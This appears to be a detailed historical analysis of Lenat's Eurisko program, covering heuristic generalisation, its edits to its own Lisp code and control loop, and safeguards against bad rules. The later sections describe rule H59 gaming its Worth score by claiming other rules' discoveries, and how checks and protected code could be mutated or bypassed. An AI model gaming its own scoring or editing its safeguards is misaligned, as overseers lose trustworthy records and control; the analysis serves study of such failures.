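The first line checks that x is a number, and the second checks that it is greater than ten. Removing the second line gives a sound generalisation, a test for any number. Removing only the first can cause an error, although it also looks like a generalisation because it leaves fewer conditions to satisfy. If x is a word, the original returns false at the first line, but the new version tries to compare the word with ten and stops.

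Eurisko derived a heuristic about AND from failures of this kind. AND sometimes means that the program should do things in sequence, and sometimes that it could do them at the same time. Removing a condition is likely to give good results only in the second case. AM's discovery of equal length was an example of the second case, because neither of the two calls in the definition of set equality depended on the other's result. Lenat considered the new heuristic interesting, but both meanings look the same in the code, and he does not explain how Eurisko could determine which one a particular AND had.

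*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* gives an example of the same difficulty outside programming. Lenat imagines an expert system for chemical spills whose three rules recommend lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, a program might replace it with lye in all three rules. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where lime only neutralises the spill. With sulphuric acid, lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, and lye does not. A program can make the substitution safely only if each rule records why it recommends lime.

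A program with a record of why each condition was in a rule could use it to decide whether to remove that condition. For example, the check that x is a number prevents an error, and H13's second condition kept H13 from repeating itself. Eurisko's restraining rules gave no such reasons and made the program avoid a whole class of changes, some of which might have been useful.

### Generality and usefulness

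In 1982 Lenat pictured a heuristic's usefulness as a curve over the tasks it might apply to. For example, drawing a diagram is a good way to judge a conjecture in geometry. In real analysis it is often misleading, because people tend to draw smooth curves and so give a function properties that the conjecture does not assume. In fields even further from geometry, the heuristic has no effect because its conditions never hold.

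Making a rule's action more specific usually raises the peak of its usefulness curve but narrows the range. More specific conditions cut off part of the curve, ideally only the harmful part, as when the advice to draw a diagram applies only to conjectures in geometry. Generalising the conditions can bring the harmful part back. In H12′ the slow test still kept it out, but H13b had no condition left to do so. Lenat suggested that the effort spent on checking relevance should depend on the shape of the curve. A rule that suddenly becomes harmful just outside its proper range needs a careful test, while one whose usefulness fades slowly needs little checking.

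Lenat said the curves were a metaphor. He had no procedure for plotting them, and researchers had not agreed on what the axes should measure. The idea that a rule gains power in proportion to the generality it loses was also a simplification. He mentioned it as an example of a claim that might prove false but still be a useful guide.

Eurisko's most general rules provide some evidence for the trade-off. The top of its hierarchy held five "weak methods", such as hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that improve the result. Eurisko could run these methods as rules, but Lenat reports that few had ever produced anything useful, so their Worth was fairly low. He found it more efficient to devise a specific heuristic for a new situation than to spend extra time following a very general one. However, Eurisko favoured specific rules as well as rules with high Worth,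 so the weak methods may have had fewer chances to succeed, and their low scores are not an independent test of the trade-off.

Lower in the hierarchy, more general rules often worked just as well. When Lenat, Simon and Bledsoe condensed AM's heuristics, they started with a tree twelve levels deep, arranged from general to specific. Most of the generalisations were at least as powerful as the rules beneath them, so the specific versions were unnecessary, and the condensed tree had only four levels. Similarly, only 2 of the 298 specialised versions of H13 looked more useful than the original.

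Lenat thought a specialised rule might still be better in some other respect, such as speed or ease of teaching, but he took the shallow tree as a warning that specialising a heuristic would usually produce nothing better than the original. Where the tree was shallow, he expected analogies between existing heuristics to be a better source of new ones than generalising or specialising them.

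## Changes to the program's own code and control loop

When Eurisko produced a bad heuristic, the rest of the program could usually keep running and delete it. A mistake in the Lisp functions that ran the heuristics could do more harm, because every rule depended on them. Such mistakes became possible when Lenat made Lisp programming one of the subjects Eurisko explored.

Eurisko worked mainly on functions that had units, which included 200 Interlisp functions and about half of Eurisko's own. Lenat's examples are MAPCAR, an Interlisp function that applies a function to each element of a list, and FindRandomSubset, a function hand-written for Eurisko. Lenat thought the units covered only a small part of Lisp, but they let Eurisko study functions as it had studied numbers. It recorded examples of what the functions returned, made conjectures about how the functions were related, and then applied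 the conjectures to its own code.

### EQ and EQUAL

Interlisp has two common tests for whether two things are the same. EQ returns true if its arguments are the same object in the computer's memory. EQUAL also returns true for separate objects with the same contents. To compare two lists, EQUAL compares their first elements and then the rest of each list in the same way, so it may have to work through both to the end. Xerox PARC's *Lists*, a chapter of the Interlisp manual, shows the difference with three variables:

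```
(SETQ A '(1 2))
(SETQ B A)
(SETQ C '(1 2))

(EQ A B)       true
(EQ A C)       false
(EQUAL A C)    true
```

A and B are two names for one list, while C is a different list that happens to have the same elements.

Eurisko started with a unit for each function and no recorded link between them. After collecting examples and non-examples of both, it conjectured that EQ was a more specialised version of EQUAL, so that whenever EQ is true, EQUAL is true as well. This is correct. A heuristic then suggested putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL, which gives a test like this:

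```
(OR (EQ x y)
    (EQUAL x y))
```

The new test always gives the same answer as EQUAL, because EQ is never true when EQUAL is false. It can save time only if EQUAL is slow when both arguments are the same object. To Lenat's surprise, it did save time. EQUAL had a small bug in Interlisp-D, the version of the language for Xerox's own Lisp machines, that made it much slower than EQ on identical arguments. The bug was fixed immediately after Eurisko exposed it.

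Lenat does not explain the bug, but EQUAL was probably failing to check first whether its two arguments were the same object. Without that check, comparing a thousand-element list with itself means going through all thousand elements, when a single address comparison would do.

Eurisko then went through its own code, replacing one function with the other. It treated a change from EQUAL to EQ as a specialisation and the reverse as a generalisation. Some of these changes improved the code, but most of the generalisations were useless and most of the specialisations introduced bugs. Lenat was not surprised, since he had chosen between the two functions fairly carefully when he wrote the program.

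Suppose the program used EQUAL to check whether a newly proposed task was already on an agenda, and each task was a list naming an operation and a concept. A new list is a separate object even if its contents match an old one's, so with EQ the check would never find a match and the agenda would fill up with duplicates. If the program instead used EQ to check whether a slot's name was IsA, switching to EQUAL would give the same answer but take longer, because Interlisp keeps only one object for each name.

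EQ was faster than EQUAL, so it was the better choice where it worked. Trailing-Edge's *Primitive Functions and Predicates* reproduces a chapter of an older Interlisp manual, from a tape that Software Preservation Group's *Interlisp family* dates to March 1981. The chapter says that EQ compiles to a single instruction while EQUAL needs a function call, and advises programmers to use EQ wherever possible. Eurisko reached almost the same advice by specialising a general heuristic, which recommended replacing a function wherever possible with a faster one that could often do the same job. The new version recommended using EQ instead of EQUAL where possible to save time.

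Neither version specified where Eurisko could make the replacement. Eurisko's records could show how often the two functions agreed, but whether an edit is safe depends on which values reach that line of code. For example, Trailing-Edge warns that EQ may return false for two equal numbers unless they are small integers. A counter compared with EQ could therefore work in every early test and fail once the count grew large. People made similar mistakes, and Xerox PARC tells programmers to check whether a list function uses EQ or EQUAL because confusing them often causes errors.

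Johnson wrote that Eurisko could use its knowledge of Lisp to make parts of itself more efficient. Its changes occasionally brought improvements, but they more often caused bugs, which this description omits. Lenat concluded that the thousands of pieces in a large program are in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change is more likely to cause an error than to produce something new. The exceptions were functions already divided into small slots.

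### NCONC and APPEND

Eurisko found another cheap replacement in NCONC, a function that joins lists end to end. APPEND does the same job but copies every list except the last, whereas NCONC changes the original lists. If A starts as (1 2) and B is (3 4), the two functions have these effects:

| Expression | Result | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (APPEND A B) | (1 2 3 4) | (1 2) |
| (NCONC A B) | (1 2 3 4) | (1 2 3 4) |

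A Lisp list is a chain of cells, each with two pointers. The CAR points to an element, and the CDR points to the next cell. In the last cell, the CDR normally points to NIL, which marks the end of the list. If A is the list (1 2), APPEND joins it to a list B by making new cells for 1 and 2 and linking the second to B. NCONC replaces the NIL in A's last cell with a pointer to B, without making new cells. This saves time and memory, and it is safe if no other part of the program needs the original A.

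Calling NCONC twice on the same lists is worse. After the first call, A and B share their last cell. The second call makes that cell point back to the start of B, so A becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on without end. A function that counts the elements of A will never finish. Repeated calls to APPEND would have returned (1 2 3 4) each time.

If two units happened to share a list of generalisations, using NCONC to add an entry for one would also add it for the other. An empty list causes a different problem because it is NIL, which has no cell for NCONC to change. If the first list passed to NCONC, A, is empty, NCONC returns the right result but leaves A empty, so code that relies on the change to A fails only in that case.

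The manual warned programmers about functions that alter their inputs. As Xerox PARC points out, the functions' names do not always show that they do this. The version of REMOVE that changes the original list is called DREMOVE, but the equivalent for APPEND is NCONC.

The similarities between EQ and NCONC led Eurisko to define a class of Lisp functions that were fast but dangerous. Lenat thought this concept was useful for Interlisp programmers. He does not say whether Eurisko used it to limit its own edits.

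EQ is dangerous because it can return a different answer from EQUAL, though it doesn't change its arguments. The danger of NCONC is that it changes its arguments while returning the same answer as APPEND. Eurisko checked for duplicate procedures by comparing their answers. This check could distinguish EQ from EQUAL, but it could not distinguish NCONC from APPEND unless it also inspected the inputs afterwards or used them again.

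### Overwriting part of an atom

Comparing EQ and EQUAL also led Eurisko to atoms, the basic Lisp objects, such as names, from which programs build lists. Eurisko defined the set of structures that can be EQUAL without being EQ, then took everything outside that set. Lenat identifies the result as atoms, although large numbers are an exception because they are atoms that can be EQUAL without being EQ.

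Eurisko became able to destroy its environment by overwriting the CDR of Lisp atoms, a development Lenat compares to the human discovery of atoms. He found it hard to stop the program from doing this.

Xerox PARC's *Litatoms* describes a named atom as having a printed name, a value, a function definition and a property list, in which a program can store further information under that name. Although a named atom is not a list cell, Interlisp-D let programs take its CDR and returned the property list. The result was officially undefined, and a draft of the manual in Xerox PARC's archive contains a note against documenting what really happened.

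Overwriting an atom's CDR in Interlisp-D would probably have replaced its property list and lost whatever the program had stored there. This would affect all code that used the atom's name, because the name always refers to the same atom. An unwanted NCONC affects only the structures that share the changed cells.

RPLACD, Interlisp's standard function for replacing a CDR, stops with an error when given an atom. A faster version, FRPLACD, compiles to one instruction and skips the check. According to Trailing-Edge, a compiled FRPLACD can "clobber NIL, producing strange and wondrous effects". NIL is an atom that marks the end of ordinary lists and also stands for "false". Its CDR should always be NIL, so that a function stepping past the end of a list still finds NIL. If NIL's CDR pointed elsewhere, the function could continue into unrelated data.

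FRPLACD most likely caused the damage, but Lenat does not name the function responsible. Xerox PARC's warning about missing checks is for two versions of the language, Interlisp-10 and Interlisp-VAX, but Lenat mentions only a third, Interlisp-D, in connection with this work. He also does not say which atoms Eurisko damaged or how often.

If FRPLACD was the cause, Eurisko's preference for faster replacements could help explain why the damage was hard to prevent. FRPLACD does exactly what RPLACD does on ordinary list cells, only faster, so the general heuristic would lead Eurisko to substitute it. If Lenat restored RPLACD in one place, Eurisko could make the same replacement again, and its heuristics could also edit any check he added in ordinary Lisp.

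Interlisp's maintainers later dealt with a related problem by changing the language. Some programs stepped through a list by repeatedly taking its CDR until they reached NIL, and they could run forever if the list ended in something else. The maintainers decided that taking the CAR or CDR of a non-list other than NIL should cause an error. Xerox PARC also describes a setting that reported only bad uses of CDR, because these caused nearly all such loops, while a fair amount of careless code took the CAR of non-lists. These checks applied to reading a CDR, so they would not have stopped a function like FRPLACD from overwriting one.

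### Failed changes to the control loop

Eurisko's changes to its three nested control loops always caused bugs. Lenat attributes this partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of models of learning. He gives no examples and does not say how many changes Eurisko tried.

Changes could cause errors because parts of the loop relied on assumptions made elsewhere in the program. For example, Eurisko re-evaluated only the top task, a shortcut that depended on ratings almost never rising while tasks waited. If Eurisko added a rule that raised the ratings of tasks that had waited a long time, a lower task might deserve to come first, but the loop would not re-evaluate it, even though the rule and the shortcut each looked reasonable on their own.

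A fault in the loop could also prevent Eurisko from detecting faults. For example, if an edit made the loop skip its reviews of finished tasks, Eurisko would lose the records it needed to detect the mistake.

Some changes to control did work. In one run, Eurisko split the Games agenda into one for Traveller and one for all other games. As it ran out of things to try in Traveller, that agenda shrank, and days later Eurisko merged it back into Games. Eurisko could also adapt the rule interpreter to the task, checking the conditions on time and memory early if resources were short, or ignoring them if the task was vital. These changes rearranged tasks and tests in ways that people had provided for. Lenat's remark about bugs seems to refer to changes in the code of the loops themselves.

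Eurisko could get stuck even if its control code was sound. Johnson reports that it sometimes produced a "mutant" heuristic that did little except trigger itself repeatedly, creating an infinite loop. He doesn't name any of these heuristics or give numbers. The altered heuristic H13b may have been one of them.

### Timing checks and loop detection

Storing the control loop as units had other benefits. Eurisko could show a user which function it was running, why it had called that function and how long it usually took. It could also compare these records with what its designers expected, such as the rule of thumb that one heuristic should take about a minute.

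Eurisko could detect and correct a heuristic whose quick relevance test, IfPotentiallyRelevant, took longer than its full one. Lenat says this happened many times with heuristics written by other heuristics. He expected the same mistake from people who added heuristics without fully understanding what the slots were for.

The check measured only speed, so it would not have caught H12′, whose quick test took about as long as the original but let too many tasks through.

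Eurisko also used past running times to detect possible infinite loops. For each function, it kept the average and variance (spread) of the time and memory used. After enough runs, it could detect when a function was taking suspiciously long. Lenat says this could reveal even subtle loops, where the code had no obvious endless recursion or circular list.

He does not give the formula, but a simple version might flag any run that exceeds the average by five standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). If a function averages 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the limit is 20 seconds. If T is the running time, μ the average and σ the standard deviation, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality gives:

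P(T ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 5, at most 1 in 26 normal runs (about 3.8 per cent) can reach the limit, whatever the pattern of running times. This assumes that the recorded average and variance are accurate and still apply. A function with the same average but a standard deviation of 30 seconds would have a limit of 160 seconds, so a loop in it would go undetected for much longer.

A long run is only a warning sign, because the function may have a large job to do, and no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The check was weakest for new code, which had no past runs to compare with. An old version's times could be misleading if the edit was meant to give the function more work. Until Eurisko had enough new measurements, it had to rely on general expectations, such as the one-minute guideline, and on the time and memory limits for each task.

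Those limits would not necessarily stop a heuristic that kept triggering itself. Each run might take only a few seconds, which would look normal, while the heuristic kept creating more work. The problem with H13b became apparent from the large number of concepts it produced.

For the Traveller battles, Lenat added three heuristics that monitored each simulation to decide whether it had ended, who was likely to win, and whether it had entered an infinite loop. One method was to compare the strengths of the two fleets. The heuristics could predict a winner if one side's advantage kept growing, or declare a draw if the strengths hardly changed over several rounds, even if each round took a normal amount of time. This worked because a battle had an obvious measure of progress, which most of Eurisko's other work lacked.

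None of these checks could reliably detect code that ran quickly but did the wrong thing. Replacing EQUAL with EQ, or APPEND with NCONC, would usually make a function faster, so its running times would look like an improvement even if it had started missing duplicates or altering lists that other units needed.

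## Rules that corrupted the scoring or deleted other rules, and the code Lenat protected

Eurisko used Worth scores to choose its rules and tasks, so a false score could lead it to choose badly even if all of its code ran correctly. Lenat's 1983 paper describes two strange bugs that arose when Eurisko was making its own heuristics. One heuristic raised its own Worth by getting credit for discoveries it had not made. Another recommended eliminating every heuristic the program had written.

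### H59 and its Worth of 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko made, and its Worth quickly rose to 999, one point below the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they examined the rule, they could not see what it was doing so well. They then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

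Johnson told the story in 1984 without naming the rule. In his version, Lenat noticed during one run that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising. Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat" by searching the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and putting its own name in their MyCreator slots.

The two versions differ on whether the rule claimed credit for conjectures or concepts, but this may be only a difference in wording. Lenat's log of a run on 20 March 1981 shows Eurisko storing each conjecture as a unit with its own Worth, as it did with concepts (Lenat 1981).

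The other difference affects how much harm the rule did. In the EnergyGun unit, MyCreator held a single name, so writing a new one would have erased the real creator. In Lenat's version, H59 became one of several discoverers, so the others would have kept their credit. The log fits his version better, because units had a slot called Creditors and many tasks listed two rules to credit.

Neither account explains how H59 came about. Eurisko did not need a goal of raising scores to produce it, only a mutation that happened to claim credit and a scoring system that rewarded the result. The rule could have been very short. Here is an invented version that uses slot names from the log:

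| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| IfFinishedWorkingOnTask | the task produced a conjecture with a Worth above 700 |
| ThenModifySlots | add H59 to the conjecture's Creditors |

Both entries are small and have the right form for their slots. Lenat had divided rules into small slots so that more mutations would make sense, and this rule is one that does. A random edit to a page of Lisp would have been much less likely to produce a working instruction to claim credit.

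### How credit and Worth guided the program

In the March 1981 log, each proposed task has a CreditTo label followed by the names of the rules to credit for it. The rules wrote these labels themselves. H1, a heuristic that proposed specialising actions that were only sometimes useful, had its own name in the code that added tasks to the agenda.

Eurisko could therefore change the names by mutating that code. In Task 153, it copied H1 and altered the slot for adding tasks. The new copy, H1-11, credited its proposals to H1-2, an earlier copy. H1-11 gained nothing from this, but the case shows that an ordinary mutation could credit a rule for proposals it had not made.

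Eurisko could also change Worth, the slot that held the scores. Within the first 50 tasks of the run, it made two variants of this slot. It later made a copy of H1 that recorded the value of its conjectures under Worth-2, where other rules would not have looked for it, instead of under Worth.

A false score could then change what the program did next. Lenat (1981) logged another run nine days later, in which Eurisko tried to generalise H19, a rule that deleted duplicates of existing units. It chose H19's Worth slot at random and replaced 150 with 814, although there is no sense in which 814 is more general than 150. Eurisko had just made another copy of H19 with the original Worth. In both cases it scheduled a task to look for uses of the copy:

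| Worth of the copy | Priority of the task |
|---|---|
| 150 | 426 |
| 814 | 758 |

Each priority is the average of the copy's Worth and 702, which was apparently the Worth of the rule that proposed the tasks. Eurisko marked both copies for destruction as duplicates, so the false score probably did little harm. But the same calculation gives a priority of about 850 for a copy with a Worth of 999.

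These copies started with the original rule's Worth unless the mutation changed it, so a copy of H59 would have started near the maximum. Most of the first copies of H1 also put their own names on the tasks they proposed, so copies of H59 might have credited themselves. Lenat does not report that Eurisko made any copies of H59.

The log also shows a milder feedback that needed no false claims. H1 calculated the Worth of a new conjecture from three quantities:

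Worth of conjecture = ½ E + ¼ W(H1) + ¼ W(concept)

Here E is a score for the evidence, and the other two terms are the Worth of H1 and of the concept the conjecture was about. If H1's Worth had risen from 500 to 900, its next conjecture would have started 100 points higher on the same evidence. A rule that had already received credit could thus produce higher-rated conjectures and earn more credit.

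### From 500 to 999 without a discovery

Lenat does not give the formula that turned credit into Worth. Suppose, as an invented example, that each credit closes a tenth of the gap between a rule's Worth, W, and the maximum:

new W = W + (1000 − W) / 10

A rule that starts at 500 has a gap of 500. Each credit leaves nine tenths of the gap, so after n credits the Worth is:

W = 1000 − 500 × 0.9ⁿ

| Credits | Worth |
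|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 550 |
| 5 | 705 |
| 10 | 826 |
| 20 | 939 |
| 40 | 993 |
| 59 | 999 |

The rule needs 59 credits to reduce the gap to 1 and reach 999. (The match with the name H59 is a coincidence.) It can collect all of them by adding its name to other rules' conjectures, without finding anything itself.

The real steps may have been much smaller. H1's Worth rose only from 703 to 707 between Tasks 18 and 151 of the log, though the log does not show what caused the rise. If each credit closed a hundredth of the remaining gap to 1,000, the climb from 500 to 999 would take 619 credits. Smaller steps would only delay the rise, as long as the rule kept receiving credit and avoided losses.

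H59 could avoid losses because it claimed credit only for conjectures that already had a high Worth. Suppose each failure takes a tenth off a rule's Worth, W, and each success closes a tenth of the gap between W and 1000. If a share p of the rule's products succeed, its expected Worth after the next product is 0.9W + 100p, which settles at 1000p. A rule whose products succeed 20 per cent of the time, the rate for new concepts in Eurisko's mathematics run, averages about 200. H59's success rate was close to 100 per cent on the work credited to it, because any failures were charged to the other rules that had done the work.

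Eurisko's broader criteria may not have corrected this. Lenat writes that a unit's value also depended on how compact it was, how little processor time it had wasted, and how useful the analogies and modifications based on it had been. A rule that only adds a name to a list is compact and takes little time, so it could still do well on the first two.

H2, a rule for removing bad heuristics, would probably have missed H59 as well. In the March 1981 log, H2 looked for rules that were credited with new units and whose earlier products had all gone unused, and it deleted those with a Worth of 175 or less. H59 had its name on conjectures that other rules had rated valuable, and its Worth was far above 175.

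Lenat does not say whether H59 caused the program to lose good concepts or waste much time, but it certainly corrupted Eurisko's records of who or what created each unit. Lenat had kept these records so that heuristics could find patterns in them, such as regularities in the units that one person had entered. Any heuristic that looked for what the best conjectures had in common would have found H59.

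The extreme score also drew attention to the problem. Many of the hand-written rules in the March log had a Worth of about 700. In the invented example, H59 would pass that value after five credits. If its Worth had stayed near 700, Lenat might have had no reason to examine it.

### Why ordinary safeguards were weak

Lenat found it especially hard to stop rules from manipulating the scoring in this way. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added. He doesn't describe the safeguards he considered or report that a rule ever disabled one, but the obvious ones could have failed.

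Other rules could have done the same thing after H59 was deleted, because any heuristic that put its name on good conjectures would have gained Worth, whatever the rest of its code did. Lenat treats H59 as an example of a general problem, though he gives no other case.

Lenat could have written a heuristic that prohibited rules from claiming each other's discoveries. It would have been a unit with its own Worth, so Eurisko could have edited it, or archived it if its Worth fell. A rule that only prevents bad changes is at a disadvantage under this kind of scoring because it creates no concepts it can get credit for. This may help explain why H19 had a Worth of only 150, although Lenat may simply have given it that value.

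A check written in Lisp would have been open to mutation too. Here is an invented one that gives a rule credit only if it made the concept:

```
(AND (EQ rule maker)
     (AddCredit rule concept))
```

Changing the AND to OR, as Eurisko did with H12, would reverse this check. If the rule is the maker, EQ returns true and Lisp skips the line that adds credit. If the rule is not the maker, EQ returns false and Lisp adds the credit. The new version would run without an error and take about the same time.

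The broken check might even have looked like an improvement in the program's records. Rules that made false claims would have gained Worth, and their apparent success would have made Eurisko more likely to use and copy them. Lenat could have added another function to test the check, but Eurisko could have edited that function too.

### The protected meta-level

Lenat's earlier fixes had made Eurisko's edits work better, but he finally decided to have a small "meta-level" of protected code that "the rest of the system could not modify". Heuristics could no longer remove safeguards that he put there.

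The paper has only one sentence about this protection. Lenat does not name the functions he protected, explain how he protected them or report testing whether a heuristic could change them. He also does not say whether any rule later received false credit in another way. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame reports finding the program files in a public archive, and those files may answer some of these questions.

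Lenat could have protected the code in several ways, some stronger than others. For example, he could have left the protected functions without units, so that Eurisko had no descriptions of them to reason with, but heuristics could still have edited the functions as Lisp lists.

Lenat could also have compiled the functions into machine instructions and removed the original lists, so that Eurisko's operators couldn't take the functions apart. But Lisp finds a function through the definition stored with its name, so a heuristic might still have replaced the whole definition.

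To prevent this, Lenat could have made the commands for changing definitions reject a set of protected names. Those commands and the set of names would then have needed protection too. Eurisko had also overwritten the CDR of atoms, which Lenat had found hard to stop. If the protected code shared the same memory, a similar fault could have damaged it, bypassing the commands for changing definitions.

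The protected code also depended on any functions it called, which could make up a much larger part of the program. In the invented credit check, a heuristic could change EQ to always return true, and the unmodified check would then accept every claim. Lenat would have needed to protect EQ as well, or give the check its own copy.

The protected meta-level was separate from the metarules, which Eurisko had defined as their own category. Lenat created the protected level to limit what the rules could modify, but other heuristics could still edit the metarules.

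Lenat thought a new category should bring some advantage. By that standard, he had a better reason to separate the protected code than to separate metarules, though he does not compare the two.

### What the protection could secure

This kind of protection can keep the crediting code as Lenat wrote it, but H59 had not changed that code. It had falsely added its own name to a conjecture's list of discoverers, and the program then credited every heuristic on the list. If Lenat had protected only the code that calculates credit, H59 would still have received credit, because that code would have used the false record.

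To stop H59, the protected code also had to control or check the names. For example, it could have recorded which heuristic was running when Eurisko created a conjecture and ignored any names that other rules added later. Lenat's remark about access to safeguards suggests that he included a check like this in the protected code, but he does not say so.

A rule could also have gained Worth in other ways:

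| What the rule does | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| edits the crediting function | protecting that function |
| adds its name to another rule's discovery | controlling or checking the records of who made what |
| writes a higher number in its own Worth slot | controlling changes to Worth |
| makes worthless conjectures that score well | a better measure of value |

Johnson includes rules for raising and lowering a concept's worth among those that Eurisko could apply to its own heuristics. Prohibiting heuristics from ever changing Worth would have blocked these normal adjustments, so the protected code would have had to distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones.

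Even with accurate records, Eurisko could have rewarded rules that did no good work. In Task 137 of the March 1981 log, H1 and its first five copies all ran on H1. Each of the six made a conjecture that specialising H1 would be worthwhile and proposed a task to do so. H1-1 differed from H1 only in the wording of its short description, and H1-4 only in a number that controlled when it printed a message, but the tasks still named both copies as rules to credit.

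Those entries were true, since each copy had proposed the task. But the copies had only repeated H1's proposal, and if this raised their Worth, Eurisko was rewarding copies that added nothing. Protecting the credit records would not have helped. By the run of 29 March, H19 was removing many such copies by comparing the slots that defined them. H19 was itself an ordinary heuristic, and Eurisko was making altered copies of it in the same run.

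### The cost of code that Eurisko could not change

AM could not change the functions that computed how interesting a concept was, and Eurisko's builders had set out to remove this limitation. Lenat partly restored it when he protected the crediting code, because a person would have to correct that code if it gave poor results in a new field.

Eurisko's work on three-dimensional chips shows how this could happen. Lenat reports that about one in 500 plausible devices was interesting, compared with one in five concepts in the mathematics run. Under the invented scoring with penalties for failure, a rule with the usual success rate in mathematics would average a Worth of 200. A rule with the usual success rate in chip design would average 2, far below the 175 at which H2 could delete it, even if the few devices it found were valuable.

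If Eurisko could have edited its scoring, it might have learned to judge each rule against others in the same field. Because the scoring was protected, Lenat would have had to make that change himself. He might also have had to update the protected code when Eurisko changed its slots. For example, a fixed function that read only Worth would have missed the conjectures scored under Worth-2.

These drawbacks would have been limited if the protected part was as small as Lenat says. Eurisko could still edit its heuristics and most of its other code, and he does not report that the protection prevented any useful change. Readers cannot tell from the paper what Lenat protected, so the examples show only how scoring that Eurisko could not edit might have caused problems.

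### The rule against machine-made rules

The other strange bug arose during an experiment by Eurisko that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised." Eurisko created a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It then chose that same heuristic as one of the first to eliminate, which Lenat writes solved the problem.

He does not describe the experiment or explain how the rule arose. It may have been an overgeneralisation from a real pattern, since most of the heuristics Eurisko made were useless. For example, a rule that deleted all 298 specialised versions of H13 would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time, but it would also have deleted the two that might have helped.

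H2 was more careful because it required both a low Worth and evidence that a rule's products had gone unused. The new heuristic checked only a rule's origin, so it applied to machine-made rules even when they performed well.

The heuristic stopped itself only because it was machine-made and made no exception for itself. If Lenat had typed in the same rule, or if it had applied only to other machine-made heuristics, it could have continued until none of them were left.

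It was also lucky that Eurisko chose the rule so early. Suppose there were 21 machine-made heuristics, including this one, and Eurisko deleted them in random order. The harmful rule would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5 per cent, of being deleted first and a 1 in 7 chance of being among the first three. On average, 10 other rules would be deleted before it.

Some of those 10 could be useful. If the 20 other rules included the 11 valuable heuristics from the mathematics run, Eurisko would lose five or six of them on average. All 11 would survive only if the harmful rule were deleted before any of them, a 1 in 12 chance.

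Lenat does not say how many rules Eurisko deleted or how it chose the order, so these figures only illustrate the risk. Deleting the rule may not have stopped the damage. If the rule had already put a separate deletion task for each heuristic on an agenda, those tasks could have remained after the rule was gone. Eurisko might have dropped them, because it re-evaluated a task's reasons before starting it, but Lenat does not mention any remaining tasks.

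Lenat reports no fix for this failure. The protected meta-level kept heuristics from changing certain code, but most heuristics were outside it. Eurisko also needed to be able to delete heuristics, as it had with H12′ and H13b. After those deletions, it had written restraining rules to prevent the same mistakes. A restraining rule written after this failure would also have been machine-made, so another rule like the one that caused the failure could have deleted it.

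Eurisko could remove a rule more safely by archiving it, as it had done with the original R26. If it had archived machine-made rules instead of deleting them, Lenat could have restored the good ones after a mistake. He does not say whether Eurisko kept copies of the heuristics it eliminated in this case.

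## How well the record supports Lenat's account

In its best-known project, Eurisko spent about 1,300 hours of processor time designing fleets for the war game Traveller. Lenat went through the results each morning, so a bad rule seldom had more than a night to do harm. His inspections make his reports of Eurisko correcting itself harder to interpret, because he was also correcting the program.

### The Traveller runs

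Players in Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament each spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet and fought battles with it. Lenat estimated that a ship had 50 parameters, such as armour and agility, with about ten possible values each. That allows roughly 10⁵⁰ ship designs, legal or not, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start from.

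At first, Eurisko changed the fleet at random, discarded designs that broke the game's rules and simulated battles between the others. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote several design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It tested these against its records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, Eurisko designed new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others. For example, if the winner had more ships and thicker armour, a large fleet with thin armour could fight a small fleet with thick armour. If fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, Eurisko kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth and tried a very different design.

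The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle against 20 large ships, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. The enemy lost its last ship in the fifth exchange, when Eurisko still had more than 40. The fleet also included a tiny defensive ship. The idea came by accident from a simulation in which one side's only survivor was a lifeboat that the other fleet could not hit in round after round.

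Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. In his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the importance of most of them, while he recognised the importance of the rest and occasionally caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time.

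The two tournament wins are the strongest evidence that the runs produced something of value, because other people organised the contest, so Lenat could not choose what counted as success. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the 1981 tournament. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet, after the organisers changed the rules to remove most of the first fleet's advantages.

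But the tournaments tested fleets that Lenat and Eurisko had produced together, so they can't confirm his 60/40 split. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, which suggests that another entrant found much of the same design. Lenat also helped win that year's final himself by explaining to his opponent that Eurisko's side could leave its unhittable ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and restart the battle as often as it liked. The opponent made a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

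### Inspection as a safeguard

If Lenat inspected the results after every 12 hours of machine time, he would have made about 108 inspections over the 1,300 hours, or fewer if he checked several machines on the same morning. A simulated battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so one machine could run 24 to 360 battles between inspections. A misleading design rule could spoil those battles and the rules Eurisko derived from them, but Lenat could remove it before the next night's run.

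This safeguard had an advantage over any that Lenat could write into the program, because no heuristic could edit his judgement. He could delete a rule if he saw that its high Worth was undeserved, as with H59, which credited itself with other rules' discoveries. He could also remove rules whose faults were obvious to a person but hard to detect from the program's records.

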